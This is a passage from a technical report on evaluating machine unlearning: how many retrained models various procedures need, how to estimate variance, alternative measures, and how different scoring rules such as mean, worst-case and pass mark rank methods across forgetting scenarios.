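| Procedure | Original models | Retrained models | Unlearning runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20,480 | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Bootstrapping | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Reuse-N-N | 1,024 | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| Reuse-N-1 | 1 | 1,024 | 20,480 |

Full needs more retrained models for this one forget set than the whole grid does at 512 per cell. An evaluator could therefore test 36 requests at the competition's level of precision with the same number of retrained models it takes to measure one request as precisely as possible.

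Bootstrapping and Reuse-N-N gave values of F similar to those from Full and kept the ranking stable. Reuse-N-1 gave FCS too low a score. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest this is because FCS adds no random noise, so its models vary too little when they all start from the same original model. The competition used Reuse-N-1, so its score for FCS, the winning method, was probably too low.

This stability has been shown only on the face dataset. The FEMNIST test used Reuse-N-N on the assumption that it would work there too, with no Full run for comparison. Other checks, such as changing the number of models or testing the attack on fresh models, left the ranking unchanged, but they also used the face dataset. To check Reuse-N-N more widely, an evaluator could repeat the measurement five times with fresh models on one forget set per scenario. That would take 15,360 retrained models, nearly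 as many as the grid requires.

There is a particular reason to doubt procedures that rely on one original model. Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 original models per setting and ran each unlearning method ten times on each. If an evaluator averages a score over I original models with J unlearning runs each, the variance of that average is

(1 / I) × (variance between original models + variance between unlearning runs / J)

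More unlearning runs from the same original model shrink only the second term. For UNSIR's forget accuracy after class removal, the variance averaged about 39 between original models and 23 between unlearning runs from the same model. The standard error would be 6.4 points with ten runs from one original model and 2.5 points with one run from each of ten original models. For a method with no randomness of its own, such as SSD, a second run from the same original model adds no information.

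A test with very few models also can't distinguish an image that is somewhat exposed from one that is badly exposed. *When unlearning is free* applies the competition's metric to FCS with only 20 pairs of models. With 20 models of each kind, the smallest error rate above zero is 5%, so no finite estimate of ε can exceed log(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9. With 512 models of each kind, the limit is about 6.2.

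Other proposals reduce the number of models by changing the measure. Wang and colleagues report that their per-example measure, IAM, needs only one extra model for comparison and that, in a test of random forgetting on CIFAR-100, it did better than attacks that used more than 100. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* requires no retrained model. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) keeps the attacks but treats them as a game in which an attacker guesses whether data came from the forget set or the test set and is scored on its advantage rather than its raw accuracy. An evaluator would need to check any of these measures against full retraining in at least one cell of each scenario before relying on it.

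### How the scoring rule picks the winner

Suppose three methods have the following invented scores, where 100 means a perfect match with retraining.

| Scenario | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98 | 74 | 80 |
| Class-wise | 100 | 74 | 82 |
| Partial-class | 96 | 73 | 78 |
| Memorised | 66 | 72 | 77 |
| Structured | 64 | 71 | 76 |
| Repeated | 62 | 74 | 33 |
| **Mean** | **81** | 73 | 71 |
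| **Worst scenario** | 62 | **71** | 33 |
| **Scenarios at 75 or above** | 3 | 0 | **5** |

A has the highest mean score, B has the highest score on its worst scenario, and C has the most passes. If the pass mark is lowered from 75 to 70, B has the most passes, with six.

The mean assumes that a point is worth the same in every scenario. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) criticises this assumption in benchmarks of language models. It is doubtful in unlearning too, because the gap that an unchanged model leaves differs so much between scenarios. The mean also lets high scores in easy scenarios offset low scores in hard ones, which is how A wins here.

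Scoring by the worst scenario prevents this, but then one noisy or unrealistic scenario can determine a method's score. The competition's organisers rejected a similar rule for single images because it barely separated the methods. A pass mark is easier for an operator to use, but someone has to justify the threshold. One option is to require a method to beat the unchanged model in every scenario and to stay within two percentage points of the retrained model's test accuracy.

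AlgoPerf uses performance profiles, which show the share of tasks on which an algorithm came within a given factor of the fastest time, for many values of that factor. The organisers turn the area under this curve into a single score. The winner under the first set of rules was fastest on only two of the eight main tasks and won by being reliable on most of them. But a profile compares each entry with the best rival, so adding a new entry can change everyone's score.

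*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) traces this difficulty to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for merging several rankings into one can always meet a few reasonable conditions. One condition is that the order of two methods shouldn't depend on where a third ranks. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) cites work by Zhang and Hardt that found a trade-off between how diverse a benchmark's tasks are and how stable its overall ranking is. A wide unlearning grid is diverse by design, so its overall ranking may be unstable.

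The safest choice is to publish each method's score for every scenario, mark the scenarios where it fails a minimum standard, and name no overall winner. An operator could then weight the scenarios by how often it expects each kind of request. A contest with prize money needs a winner, and its organisers should set the rule for choosing one before they see any results.

### When a narrower test is enough

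Some operators face only one kind of forgetting request. A face-recognition company whose classes are people, for example, mainly needs to know how well a method handles class-wise forgetting. A method that fails on backdoors may still suit it, and the company would do better to spend its money on testing more classes and more original models than on covering a wide range of scenarios.

Deletion requests can also arrive in a simpler order than the worst case. Cianfarani and Cohen describe a company that lets people query a model before its release, collects all their deletion requests, unlearns the data in one batch and then publishes the weights. Because that company unlearns only once, it doesn't need to test how a method handles repeated requests.

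Their work also bears on whether worst-case forget sets are realistic. They distinguish individual requesters, who know only their own data and what they can learn from the model, from collective requesters, who can act on knowledge of the whole training set. Participants in a medical study who don't know each other's identities can't coordinate to choose the most damaging set of deletions, but members of an authors' guild could try. A worst case found by searching the whole dataset is therefore more relevant to the guild than to the study. Even for the guild, it is an upper limit on the damage, because most people who ask for deletion don't want to harm the model.

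These are good reasons for an operator to test narrowly, but they don't support broad claims about a method. A paper that tests its method only on removing whole classes can fairly recommend it for that task.

The amount of computation required is a stronger objection. If reviewers expected every new method to come with 18,432 retrained models, small groups could not publish, and the field would have fewer ideas to test. Work on AlgoPerf has already included attempts to reduce computation. The 2024 AlgoPerf competition gave self-tuning entries three times the usual running time, and *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) gives them 1.5 times.

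For unlearning, one group could produce the retrained models once and publish their outputs, so that anyone with a new method could compare its results with them. The confidence values of 512 models on 1,000 forgotten images are only about half a million numbers. Developers would still need enough computation to run their own method in each cell, and *SUPREME* can spread that work over several GPUs. The organisers would have to keep the outputs for the hidden scenarios private and run the entries on those scenarios themselves, as Kaggle's servers did in 2023.
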